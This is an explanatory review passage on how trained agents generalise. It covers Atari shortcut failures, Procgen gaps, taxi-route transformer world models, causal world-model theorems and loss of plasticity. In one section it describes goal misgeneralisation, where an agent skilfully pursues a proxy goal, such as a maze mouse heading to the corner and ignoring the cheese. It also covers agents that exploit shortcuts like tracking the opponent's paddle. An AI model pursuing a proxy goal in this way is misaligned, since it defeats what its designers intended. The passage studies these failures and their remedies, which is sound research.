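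How far scores fell depended heavily on the details of the change. Recolouring all the blocks in Breakout did not hurt PPO (391 points before, 413 after), but recolouring the paddle and ball reduced its score to 4. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, M-DQN, a variant of DQN, made 40 crossings when the cars were parked at the edge and almost none when some were parked elsewhere. The agent had probably learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, which works well in moving traffic but leaves it stuck waiting for a parked car.

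Agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels lost less performance. SCoBots, the most robust of these, uses a decision tree to choose its actions and lost less than 30 per cent in nine of the 15 games. Changes of colour hardly affected object-based agents, since colour never reaches the policy. In the altered Pong, the score of an agent that saw only the outlined objects fell from 18 to 12, a much smaller loss than PPO's. But most changes to gameplay still caused large losses, and every object-based agent scored zero in a version of Kangaroo without monkeys and coconuts.

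### Does a drop prove a shortcut?

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts, but the evidence is stronger in some games than in others. In Pong, the researchers suspected a specific cue, changed only that cue and saw the failure they had predicted. In Boxing, the rules and the positions of the figures stayed the same, so the failure must come from the figure's appearance. But PPO receives the game in greyscale, so a new colour changes only the brightness of its input, which may also have made some objects harder to pick out.

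Kangaroo differs because removing the monkeys also removes a source of points. Players can score by punching monkeys, collecting fruit or climbing up to rescue a baby kangaroo. PPO scored 13,525 points on the original game, more than four times the professional testers' score, and Blüml and colleagues observe that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue. An agent that had earned its reward by punching was maximising the score as the game defined it, so its failure without monkeys need not involve a misleading cue. Its score of zero still shows that it had not learned to head for the baby when there was nothing to punch. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), from the group behind the software, acknowledge more generally that some modifications may change the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes comparisons ambiguous.

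The comparison with people has problems of its own:

- **Learning.** People had 15 minutes on the altered game and could learn from their mistakes throughout, while the agents were frozen.
- **Practice.** Everyone played the original game first, after only a few minutes of training, and no control group played the original twice. Some of the improvement may therefore be ordinary practice.
- **Notice.** A sample instruction page for Freeway includes the line "All cars are stopped". The study also asked players to identify the change, so it isn't clear how many knew it in advance. For those who did, the change was announced, whereas for the agents it was hidden.
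- **Prior knowledge.** A person who has never played Freeway knows what a road is and that a parked car is harmless. The agents had seen nothing but one game.

The scores are also noisy. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two versions overlap in seven of the 13 games where people improved. In Boxing, people scored below random play on both versions, so their small gain is weak evidence about whether any skill carried over. Scores in Asterix rose partly because the altered game awards more points, as even random play scored nine times as much on it.

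These problems weaken the claim that people adapt and agents don't, but the human data still serves its main purpose, which is to check that the altered games aren't harder for people. PPO played the altered Pong about as well as people with half an hour's practice. IMPALA still clearly outscored the volunteers in five of the 15 altered games, including Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The study shows that the agents' high scores depended on details of the original games. It doesn't show how quickly the agents would recover with a few more hours of training, because nobody trained them on the altered games.

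### Why later tests gave different numbers

*Schema Networks* (2017) had already shown this sensitivity to small changes. It trained A3C, an earlier algorithm, on Breakout and then moved the paddle up by a few pixels, which was enough to make the agent play worse.

Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this kind of test by shifting the whole picture within its empty border. They compared a pixel-based PPO agent with agents that receive a list of objects and their coordinates, measured either from a fixed point on the screen or from the player's figure. The table shows how much of its score each agent lost under the shift and in a selection of HackAtari variations.

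| Agent's input | Loss when the picture shifts | Loss on HackAtari variations |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | 7% |
| Coordinates from a fixed point, simple network | 44% | 62% |
| Coordinates from a fixed point, transformer | 50% | 30% |
| Coordinates from the player, simple network | 5% | 7% |
| Coordinates from the player, transformer | about 1% | 4% |

The pixel agent's loss of 7 per cent seems to contradict the collapses of 2025, and in the later study object lists did worse than pixels unless the coordinates were relative. The two studies used different games and variations, and the later one trained for only 40 million frames. It also used the lowest possible score as its baseline instead of the score from random play. An overall figure for robustness on HackAtari therefore depends heavily on which variations the researchers choose and how they average them.

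Relative coordinates reliably protect a policy against one kind of change. If everything on the screen moves by the same amount, the distances from the player don't change, so the policy receives exactly the same input. But the designer has to know in advance which object to measure from. In a game of tag with distracting figures, an agent that measured from itself made 22.4 catches per episode, while one that measured from a fixed landmark made 1.4. Relative coordinates would also leave the Pong shortcut available, because they still include the position of the opponent's paddle.

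Delfosse and colleagues rebuilt the games from scratch in *JAXtari*, which lets researchers edit the rules directly. They trained PPO on 15 rebuilt games and tested it on altered versions. Scores fell in most cases, and in several games they fell when only the drawings of the objects changed. These results support the 2025 finding with a wider range of changes, though they come from the same research group.

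### Training on many levels

One remedy is to vary the game during training so that shortcuts stop working. CoinRun, a platform game from 2019, and Procgen, a collection of games from 2020, generate their levels automatically, so researchers can train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on new ones from the same generator. Cobbe and colleagues, who created both, found that agents can overfit even to large sets of training levels, and that the gap in performance between training levels and new ones narrows as the number of training levels grows.

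Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared PPO agents' scores on new levels with random play on the same levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games and then played 100 new ones. They clearly beat random play in five games, including Fruitbot, where they scored 22.9 against −2.7. In Heist, which involves finding keys in a maze, they scored 2.9 against 3.2 for random play, so nothing measurable had carried over from training.

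Tripling the training on Heist raised the agent's score on its 200 training levels to 6.9, about twice that of random play, but didn't change its score on new levels. Keshari used little training, so scores on other games might improve with more.

### Hidden uncertainty in a visible game

Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that limited training makes a new level partly observed, even though the player can see the whole screen. Several sets of rules may fit every training level, and the player can't tell from the screen which set holds in the new one. The true rules then act as a hidden part of the state. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the agent can't see the whole state, and "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

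For example, suppose an agent must leave a room by one of two doors. In every training level, the door that opens is both red and arched, and the other door is neither. In a new level, one door is red and the other is arched. Given what the agent has seen, there is a 60 per cent chance that colour marks the exit and a 40 per cent chance that shape does. If the agent tries the locked door, it stays where it was and can try again.

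| Policy in the new level | Leaves within 10 tries | Average number of tries |
|---|---|---|
| Always try the red door | 60% | no finite average |
| Pick a door at random each time | 99.9% | 2 |
| Try the red door, then the arched one | 100% | 1.4 |

The first policy is perfect in training, where the red door always opens on the first try. In 40 per cent of cases in the new level, it pushes against the same locked door forever because the room looks the same after each failure. Choosing a door at random would have looked worse in training because it would have taken two tries on average instead of one. The best policy has to remember what it has tried, although memory was useless on every training level.

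This is why generalisation is harder for an agent than for a system that labels pictures. A labelling system gets one guess per picture, so its best choice is the most likely label, whereas an agent can try again and use what it learned from the first attempt to improve the second. Ghosh and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same problem, and reported significant gains on Procgen.

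Keshari's results fit this argument. A trained PPO policy assigns a probability to each action, and the tester can either draw actions at random with those probabilities or always take the most likely one. On new levels of Miner, the same policies scored 5.9 with random draws and 0.6 with the most likely action, while purely random play scored 1.2. Keshari suggests that an agent that always takes its top choice may repeat a failing route that a random action would have interrupted. He didn't test this explanation directly, but he did test a rival one. Several buttons in these games have the same effect, so the best move's probability might have been split among them, leaving a worse move ranked first. Adding together the probabilities of equivalent buttons didn't raise the score in Miner above random play.

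In Fruitbot, however, agents scored higher when they took the most likely action than when they sampled actions randomly (25.8 against 22.9). Adding randomness therefore does not always help. It helps mainly when the agent is unsure and a mistake does little harm.

### When the wrong goal survives

An agent that loses its cue in Pong plays badly. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains skilful in the new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mouse in a maze. The mouse is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same behaviour in nearly every training maze. If the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that learned to go to the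 corner will go there efficiently and ignore the cheese.

Varied training doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 mazes with different walls, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one. If reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, a policy of always going to the corner averages at least 0.999. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best possible score, it may stop at this policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as a success if the share of training levels that tell the two goals apart is no larger than the error allowed in training. In new mazes with the cheese mostly elsewhere, the corner policy would fail almost every time.

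Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this by choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the policy's score on a level and the score of the best policy for that level. While the mouse ignores the cheese, its regret is zero in mazes with the cheese in the corner and 1 in the others. A program that searches for levels with high regret will therefore keep producing mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the policy changes. Ideally, training minimises the largest regret any choice of levels could cause. They prove that a policy within ε of this ideal is also within ε of the best possible score on any mixture of levels the generator can produce.

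In experiments with grid mazes, ordinary random variation led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but they don't have the guarantee in the proof because they don't always find the ideal policy. The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual levels and that the generator can create them. In Pong, a generator that varied only the ball's speed and starting position would probably never expose the shortcut, because the opponent would still follow the ball. Someone would have to let the generator vary the opponent's behaviour too.

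*JAXtari* makes that kind of variation practical because researchers can edit a game's rules and complete 100 million training steps from pixels in under an hour on one graphics processor. Delfosse and colleagues therefore propose training across many altered games, although the agents in their robustness tests trained only on unmodified games.

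## A taxi-route model forced to take detours

A driver with a map can plan a new route after a wrong turn, while one who has only memorised good routes may be lost as soon as the taxi leaves them. In this broad sense a map is a world model, an internal representation of how the environment is built and responds, which an agent uses to choose actions. Scores on familiar trips don't show whether an agent has something like a map or has only memorised routes. Researchers have looked for this difference in models that give directions in Manhattan, where they can compare what a model has learned with the real street plan.

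### Learning the streets from lists of turns

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to give turn-by-turn directions. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. Each training ride lists the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as north or south-west, and an end marker. The models learn to predict the next item in the list and are never given the map.

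The researchers produced three sets of rides and trained a separate model on each. The first two sets connect the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi trips from early 2014. Rides in the first set (2.9 million) always follow the shortest route. Rides in the second (31 million) follow the shortest route after random delays have lengthened the streets, which gives several routes for the same trip. The third set consists of 91 million random walks, which start anywhere and turn at random, and whose destination is the intersection where they stop.

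Vafa and colleagues then tested the models on trips that hadn't appeared in training. For each model, 96 to 99 per cent of rides were valid, meaning they followed real streets to the destination. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

In the detour test, each turn the model chose had a fixed probability of being replaced with a random legal turn or, in a harsher version, with the legal turn the model had ranked lowest. The model then had to continue from wherever this led. The streets stayed the same, and the destination could still be reached within 100 moves after every replacement. The table gives the share of rides that were still valid.

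| Training rides | Replacement | 0% of turns | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | Lowest-ranked | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with delays | Random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with delays | Lowest-ranked | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | Random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
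| Random walks | Lowest-ranked | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest-path model's share of valid rides fell only to 0.69, but a single detour was probably enough to spoil nearly every ride that had one. Shortest routes in the held-out data average about 39 moves, so when 1 per cent of moves are replaced, roughly 68 per cent of rides should contain no detour. That is almost exactly the share of rides that were valid.

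### Why wandering helps

Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the shortest-path training data include no examples of how to continue after one. A forced wrong turn therefore produces a combination of destination and past moves that appeared in no training ride. Random walks include many wrong turns and cover each street segment more than 400,000 times on average, on the way to many different destinations, so a forced turn leads to situations similar to those in the training data.

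The random-walk model's advantage more likely comes from the variety of turns in its training rides than from its size or amount of data. It did have far more data than the shortest-path model and a much bigger network (1.5 billion parameters against 89 million). But the model trained on shortest paths with delays also had 1.5 billion parameters, and over five passes through its data it processed about 8.4 billion items, against 4.7 billion for the random-walk model. It still handled detours no better than the small shortest-path model did.

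Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in the board game Othello. They replaced 10 per cent of each model's moves with random legal ones. A model trained on championship games then produced a valid game only 5 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for a model trained on computer-generated games.

### Evidence that the map was missing

Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the three models had recovered the street plan, including the one that handled most detours. They argued that producing legal next turns is weak evidence that a model has learned a map. They illustrated this with a simplified version of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

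The paper's own tests use longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination can be continued in exactly the same ways. The compression score measures how often a model's output fits this rule. It was 0.10 for the shortest-path model, 0.05 for the model trained with delays and 0.50 for the random-walk model.

They also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map had to include streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. As a check, they drew another map from correct routes with random errors inserted at the model's error rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so random errors didn't seem to explain the impossible streets and flyovers.

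### Losing one's place on a good map

A model can produce an illegal turn because its map is wrong or because its estimate of the taxi's position is wrong, even if the map is correct. The routes alone don't show which error occurred, so *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the random-walk model's internals. It found that the model has a good map but sometimes gets the taxi's position wrong.

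The network has 48 layers, and each layer represents the current point in the ride as 1,600 numbers. For every intersection, Beckmann and colleagues averaged these numbers over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which left a pattern specific to that intersection. On new rides, the closest pattern at layer 18 identified the taxi's position 99.7 per cent of the time. The network also encodes the streets. Given the numbers at one intersection and a proposed move, a linear formula identified the correct next intersection in 89 per cent of cases, even for starting points not used to fit the formula.

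Researchers may be able to read a pattern that has no effect on what a model does, so they also edited the patterns to test their effect. When a taxi was one move from its destination, they replaced the pattern for its true position with the pattern for another intersection, also one move from the destination but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and it did so in only 8 per cent of cases when the added pattern belonged to a random intersection.

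The model also has an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they removed this signal, more than 99 per cent of moves remained legal, but the share of rides that reached a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent. Staying on the streets and heading for the destination therefore depend on different mechanisms.

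The failures come from losing track of position. The model relies on its position estimates from recent moves instead of recalculating its position from the whole list of turns. The patterns for more than 4,500 intersections also share a small part of the available space, so they overlap. When the signal for the true intersection is weak, noise can make the pattern for another intersection the strongest, and a turn that is legal there may not exist at the taxi's actual location. Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same exits tend to have similar patterns.

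The signal becomes much weaker when the taxi has been driving for a long time and is still far from its destination. Training rides rarely produce that combination, since the median ride starts nine moves from its destination, compared with 32 for the trips used for the tangled map. Beckmann and colleagues reran trips of this longer kind as a "stress test" and counted the states where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These made up 0.1 per cent of states on training-type rides and 5.4 per cent under the stress test, where they accounted for 57 per cent of the illegal moves.

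Detours cause the same problem indirectly. A forced turn by itself weakens the position signal no more than a turn the model chose. But the harshest version of the test replaces three quarters of the model's choices with the lowest-ranked turn, so the taxi drifts away from its destination for dozens of moves. By move 60, it is typically about 30 moves away.

To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's pattern after every move, which strengthened the position signal throughout the ride.

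| Test of the random-walk model | Unedited | Position signal strengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Stress-test rides without an illegal move | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides that reach the destination, with the lowest-ranked turn forced 75% of the time | 63.1% | 71.9% |
| Compression score | 0.524 | 0.691 |

The unedited detour figure is higher than the 51 per cent that Vafa and colleagues reported, but their figure had a standard error of five percentage points. Other edits support the same conclusion. In the stress test, clearing the noise from the position signal just before an illegal move cut the probability of one by 63 to 90 per cent, depending on the type of failure. In the detour test, random edits of the same size cut it by at most 9 per cent.

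These edits identify a cause of the failures, but the model couldn't make them itself because they required the true position, which the researchers supplied. Even with the stronger signal, 28 per cent of the detour rides failed, so poor position tracking may not be the only cause.

### Which conclusions survive

The detour results are still valid, and near-perfect prediction of the next turn is still poor evidence of robustness, but the claim that the random-walk model lacks a map does not hold up. Beckmann and colleagues also cast doubt on using the compression score to test for a map. In all 146 pairs of routes they inspected, the model had the right intersection at the end of both routes, yet 94 of the pairs failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score seems to depend mainly on how difficult the rest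 of the ride is.

None of this explains the shortest-path model, which usually failed after a single detour. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to all three models, the internals of the other two looked very different from those of the shortest-path model.

| Measurement | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with delays | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified correctly at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
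| Intersections where editing the position usually changes the turn as expected | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Next intersection predicted correctly | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Typical error when the compass steers the taxi | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The two models trained on shortest routes can track direction but have hardly any usable map. That was enough for ordinary trips, much as following the opponent's paddle was enough in Pong until the opponent stood still. A different readout, which Beckmann and colleagues trained specifically to identify positions, was right 92 per cent of the time on the shortest-path model, so that model does contain some information about position. However, editing this information changed the next turn as intended in at most 36 per cent of cases.

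A good map doesn't guarantee good navigation either. In the harshest detour test, two smaller random-walk models with maps of broadly similar quality reached the destination in about 78 per cent of rides, compared with 63 per cent for the large one. They lost their place less often, perhaps because they trained for six passes through the data instead of one. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that training on more long rides that are still far from their destination might help further, but they didn't test this.

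Training on random walks also makes a model take roundabout routes. For destinations 10 to 25 moves away, the large model's successful rides were on average 3.7 times as long as the shortest route. Beckmann and colleagues cut this to 1.3 times by adjusting a single internal signal, though the share of rides that ended at the destination fell from 95 to 89 per cent. Much of the inefficiency therefore came from imitating the training data and could be removed without destroying the model's internal map.

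Another possible remedy is to change what the model has to predict. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, train models to predict several future moves at once, which makes the internal states of different routes more similar when those routes share a future. Used alone, this training can teach the model connections that don't exist. In a toy example with the routes A–C–E and B–D–E, it also strengthened a step from A to D that no training route contained. They therefore add a penalty when a predicted internal state differs from the one the model later reaches. They report that their models produce more legal routes and handle disturbances better, in tests that include the Manhattan rides.

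### Why coping with many changes requires a causal model

The random-walk model shows that an agent can have a map and still fail. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) partly answers whether an agent can do without one. It proves that if an agent has low regret under every one of a large set of shifts, its choices across those shifts contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. A causal model specifies what influences what and with what probability, and so predicts the effect of deliberately changing something. The reconstruction is exact when regret is zero, but for small regret its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be impossible to detect.

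A version of the delivery problem with two variables shows how the proof works. Suppose the bridge has a warning light that is on one day in ten in the training records. The bridge is closed on half of the days when the light is on and on a tenth of the other days, which makes 14 per cent of days overall. These records fit equally well whether the light prompts staff to close the bridge or closing the bridge tends to switch on the light.

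Now somebody forces the light on. The agent knows this but must choose a road before it sees the light or the bridge. As before, the bridge earns 48 points if it is open and nothing if it is closed, and the ring road earns 40. If the light causes closures, the bridge is closed half the time and earns 24 points on average, so the ring road is better. If closures cause the light, forcing it on doesn't affect the bridge, which earns about 41 points on average, slightly more than the ring road. An agent that reliably chooses the right road must have some information about which causes which, and more records of the same kind would never provide it.

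The agent's choices also reveal the probabilities. Let c be the chance that the bridge is closed when someone forces the light on. If the agent takes the ring road, this shows only that c is above 1/6. To find its value, a tester tries a mixture of two shifts. With probability q, the light is on and the bridge responds as it normally would. Otherwise, the tester turns the light off and holds the bridge open. The expected advantage of the bridge over the ring road is then

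q·(48(1 − c) − 40) + (1 − q)·(48 − 40) = 8 − 48·c·q.

An optimal agent takes the bridge when q is below 1/(6c) and the ring road when q is above it. If the agent switches at q = 1/3, then c must be 1/2. The tester can find the chance of closure with the light forced off in a similar way, by mixing in a closed bridge instead of an open one. If that chance is 0.1, the light must influence the bridge, because the chance of closure changes with the light's setting. The general proof repeats this for every relevant variable, starting with those that affect the reward directly and working back to their causes.

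The theorem requires strong assumptions. The agent must cope with every mixture of "local" shifts, which fix or transform variables' values without reference to other variables, and these shifts must cover the whole environment. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the result excludes a few finely balanced cases. The agent's decision also must not affect the variables that determine its reward. A van that cannot influence the bridge meets this condition, but a taxi does not, because every turn changes its position. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

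They also assume that the agent is told about each shift, which makes the result stronger. An agent that can handle unannounced shifts can also handle announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so it needs at least as much information about its environment as an agent that is told.

### Many goals in an unchanging world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for an agent whose environment stays the same while its goals vary. The environment has finitely many states, all of them visible to the agent, and each can be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching the depot and then loading the van, or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its policy then determines the probability P of each transition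 between states, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.7 and goals can have 100 steps, an agent that succeeds 90 per cent as often as an optimal agent determines P to within 0.07. One that succeeds only half as often as an optimal agent still determines it to within about 0.09. Competence at long tasks therefore requires accurate information about the dynamics, even if the agent often fails.

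The proof works by offering the agent a bet. Suppose a stiff door opens with probability P at each push. The agent must push it 100 times, and it can succeed either by opening the door at most r times or by opening it more than r times. Its actions show which of the two it is pursuing. As r increases, a good agent switches from aiming for more than r openings to aiming for at most r. The switch happens when r is close to 100P, so if the agent switches at about 70, P is about 0.7.

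The theorem does not apply to an agent whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can learn which action is best without learning any of the transition probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that its policy reveals nothing useful about them. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states, where the agents broke the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

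*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they only partly observe. The extension has limits. For example, if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities, so they can't be inferred from it.

Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. If the warning light and the bridge always change in the same step, an agent can predict how they will behave together, and plan for any goal, without knowing which causes the other. It needs to know that only when someone interferes with one of them.

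### When only a few things change

Neither theorem shows that an agent needs a world model if it faces only a narrow set of changes. If the only change is the bridge closing, an agent that takes the faster road adapts perfectly without knowing what causes closures. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with a smaller set of shifts still requires some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much. An agent without an adequate causal model must exceed the regret limit under at least one shift in the full set, but that shift may never occur in practice.

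The theorems also concern the information in an agent's choices, not how the agent makes them. Richens and colleagues stress that their result doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. Richens and Everitt prove, conversely, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out a good policy for any of the shifts they consider. But an agent may fail to use what it has learned, as the random-walk model does when it loses track of its position.

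The Manhattan detours are a narrow test because they move the taxi to unexpected places but never change the streets. If a street closed, the random-walk model's accurate map would be wrong there. A frozen model would keep treating the street as open, and its input, which contains only the origin, destination and past turns, can't include the closure.

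## A simulated walker whose floor friction keeps changing

An agent with frozen parameters cannot learn that a street has closed. Letting it keep learning during use is an obvious remedy, but this helps only if the agent can still learn after long training. In Slippery Ant, a simulated robot must repeatedly relearn how to walk as the floor's friction changes, and a standard algorithm gradually loses the ability to relearn. Researchers disagree about the cause.

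### The walker and its algorithm

The ant has four legs and eight joints, and its policy sets the torque at each joint. It earns reward for moving forward, plus one point per step, minus penalties for large torques and hard contacts. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so an ant that stays upright without moving forward scores about 1,000.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, changed the friction between the ant's feet and the floor every 2 million steps. They drew each value between 0.02 and 2.00 on a logarithmic scale, so half are below 0.2 and a typical change multiplies or divides the friction by four or five. The change is hidden because the ant's observations don't include the friction. An earlier version of the task, in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), used a far wider range, from 0.0001 to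 10,000, with a new value every 10 million steps.

The walker learns with PPO, which collects a batch of experience with the current policy and estimates how much better or worse each action was than the policy's average in that situation. It then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable. The incentive to change an action's probability further disappears once it has moved by a set fraction, here 20 per cent, from its value at the start of the update.

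### What happened to the scores

Standard PPO walked well until the first change in friction, then did worse and worse. Part of the problem was Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. With the standard settings, 10 per cent of a new gradient enters the first average, but only 0.1 per cent of its square enters the second. A gradient much larger than all earlier ones therefore produces an update of about 0.1/√0.001, or 3.2 times the learning rate. If both averages take in 1 per cent of their new values, the update is only 0.1 times the learning rate. Dohare and colleagues' "tuned Adam" used these equal settings. It performed much better than standard PPO but still declined after the first two changes.

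Two additions to tuned Adam largely stopped the decline. The first was weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. The second combined weaker weight decay with continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing a few little-used parts of the network. Dohare and colleagues show the scores as curves, averaged over 100 runs. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) later repeated the experiment in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, where the methods that kept adapting scored about 4,000 points per episode.

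PPO can fail even when the floor's friction stays constant. With friction held at an intermediate value, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. Experiments on this kind of task usually stop at 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse. According to Dohare and colleagues, performance collapsed because the ant forgot a gait it had learned and loss of plasticity kept it from learning the gait again.

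Only strong weight decay prevented the decline, and it left the ant with a mediocre gait. A two-legged robot still declined somewhat with weight decay. Continual backpropagation with a tenth as much weight decay worked on all three robots tested, and the ant kept improving for the full 50 million steps when floor friction stayed constant.

### Continual backpropagation, step by step

A network's hidden units are small calculators, each of which combines the outputs of the layer before it and passes the result on. After every ordinary training update, continual backpropagation does the following in each hidden layer:

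1. It updates each unit's utility u, an estimate of how much the unit contributes to the next layer: u ← 0.99·u + 0.01·|h|·Σ|w|. Here h is the unit's output, and the sum runs over its outgoing weights w.
2. It adds one to each unit's age. Only units older than a threshold, 10,000 updates for the ant, are eligible for replacement.
3. It adds a small fraction of the number of eligible units to a counter. For the ant, the fraction is 0.0001 and a layer has 256 units, so the counter reaches 1 about every 40 updates.
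4. When the counter passes 1, it replaces the eligible unit with the lowest utility. The new unit gets random incoming weights, outgoing weights of zero, and a utility and age of zero. The counter then goes down by one.

The zero outgoing weights keep the new unit from disturbing what the network already does. They also give it the lowest possible utility, so without the age threshold the algorithm would immediately replace it.

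This preserves most of what the network has learned. In a series of image-sorting tasks, a network trained this way reached its best accuracy on the 5,000th task after ten passes through the data, while a new network needed about 125.

### Inactive units, large weights and flat directions

Dohare and colleagues found three changes that accompany loss of plasticity:

- **Inactive units.** The units in these networks output zero whenever their combined input is negative. If a unit outputs zero for every input, its gradient is zero too, so training no longer changes its incoming weights. In a series of 800 image tasks, up to a quarter of the units died in this way.
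- **Growing weights.** The larger the weights, the less a given update changes the network's behaviour.
- **Loss of diversity.** Units become so similar that a few of them could produce the output of the whole layer.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2025) describes the second change as a fall in the effective learning rate. If a network's output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its weights, doubling the weights divides this rate by four under plain gradient descent and by two under Adam. Raising the rate again during training improved results on several problems, including reinforcement learning. The increase has to be temporary because the network needs small steps for fine adjustments.

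None of the three changes explains every case of loss of plasticity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the loss worse but left all three measures about the same.

Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, propose a common mechanism based on curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the error changes as the weights move in a given direction. In their simplified model, each training step multiplies the error along a direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the curvature. With η = 0.01, after 1,000 steps 0.004 per cent of the error remains along a direction with λ = 1, and 90 per cent remains along one with λ = 0.01. If most of the error on a new task lies in nearly flat directions, the network can't learn the task in the steps available.

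In a series of image tasks, the network had fewer usable directions at the start of later tasks, and its accuracy fell too. Prakash and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified network of unlimited width, tasks that differ only in how the pixels are shuffled have the same relevant geometry. This suggests that earlier training, not the new task, flattens the directions. Their remedy combines weight decay with a term that rewards diversity among the units, and it preserved plasticity on all four problems tested, including Slippery Ant. The diversity term alone failed on all four. Curvature is therefore a plausible common factor, but because the remedy also shrinks the weights, its success doesn't establish whether the change in curvature or the smaller weights preserved plasticity.

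### When the policy's randomness runs out

Grieco and colleagues offer an explanation that applies only to agents that choose continuous actions, such as torques. PPO's network outputs an average action μ for each joint, and the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ. Training adjusts σ along with the weights. Once the ant has a good gait, random deviations mostly reduce its reward, so training probably tends to shrink the noise.

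Shrinking noise makes PPO's updates more violent. For one joint, the log-probability of an action a is

ln π(a) = −(a − μ)² / (2σ²) − ln σ + constant,

and its slope with respect to μ is (a − μ)/σ². A typical sampled action lies about σ away from μ, so the slope is about σ/σ² = 1/σ. PPO's objective uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. At the start of an update, the curvature of this ratio is

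[((a − μ)/σ)² − 1] / σ².

The expression in brackets has the same typical size whatever σ is, so the curvature scales as 1/σ². Gradient descent overshoots if the learning rate is more than 2 divided by the curvature. The table gives each quantity relative to its value at σ = 1.

| Action noise σ | Gradient | Curvature | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1/4 |
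| 0.2 | 5 | 25 | 1/25 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 1/100 |

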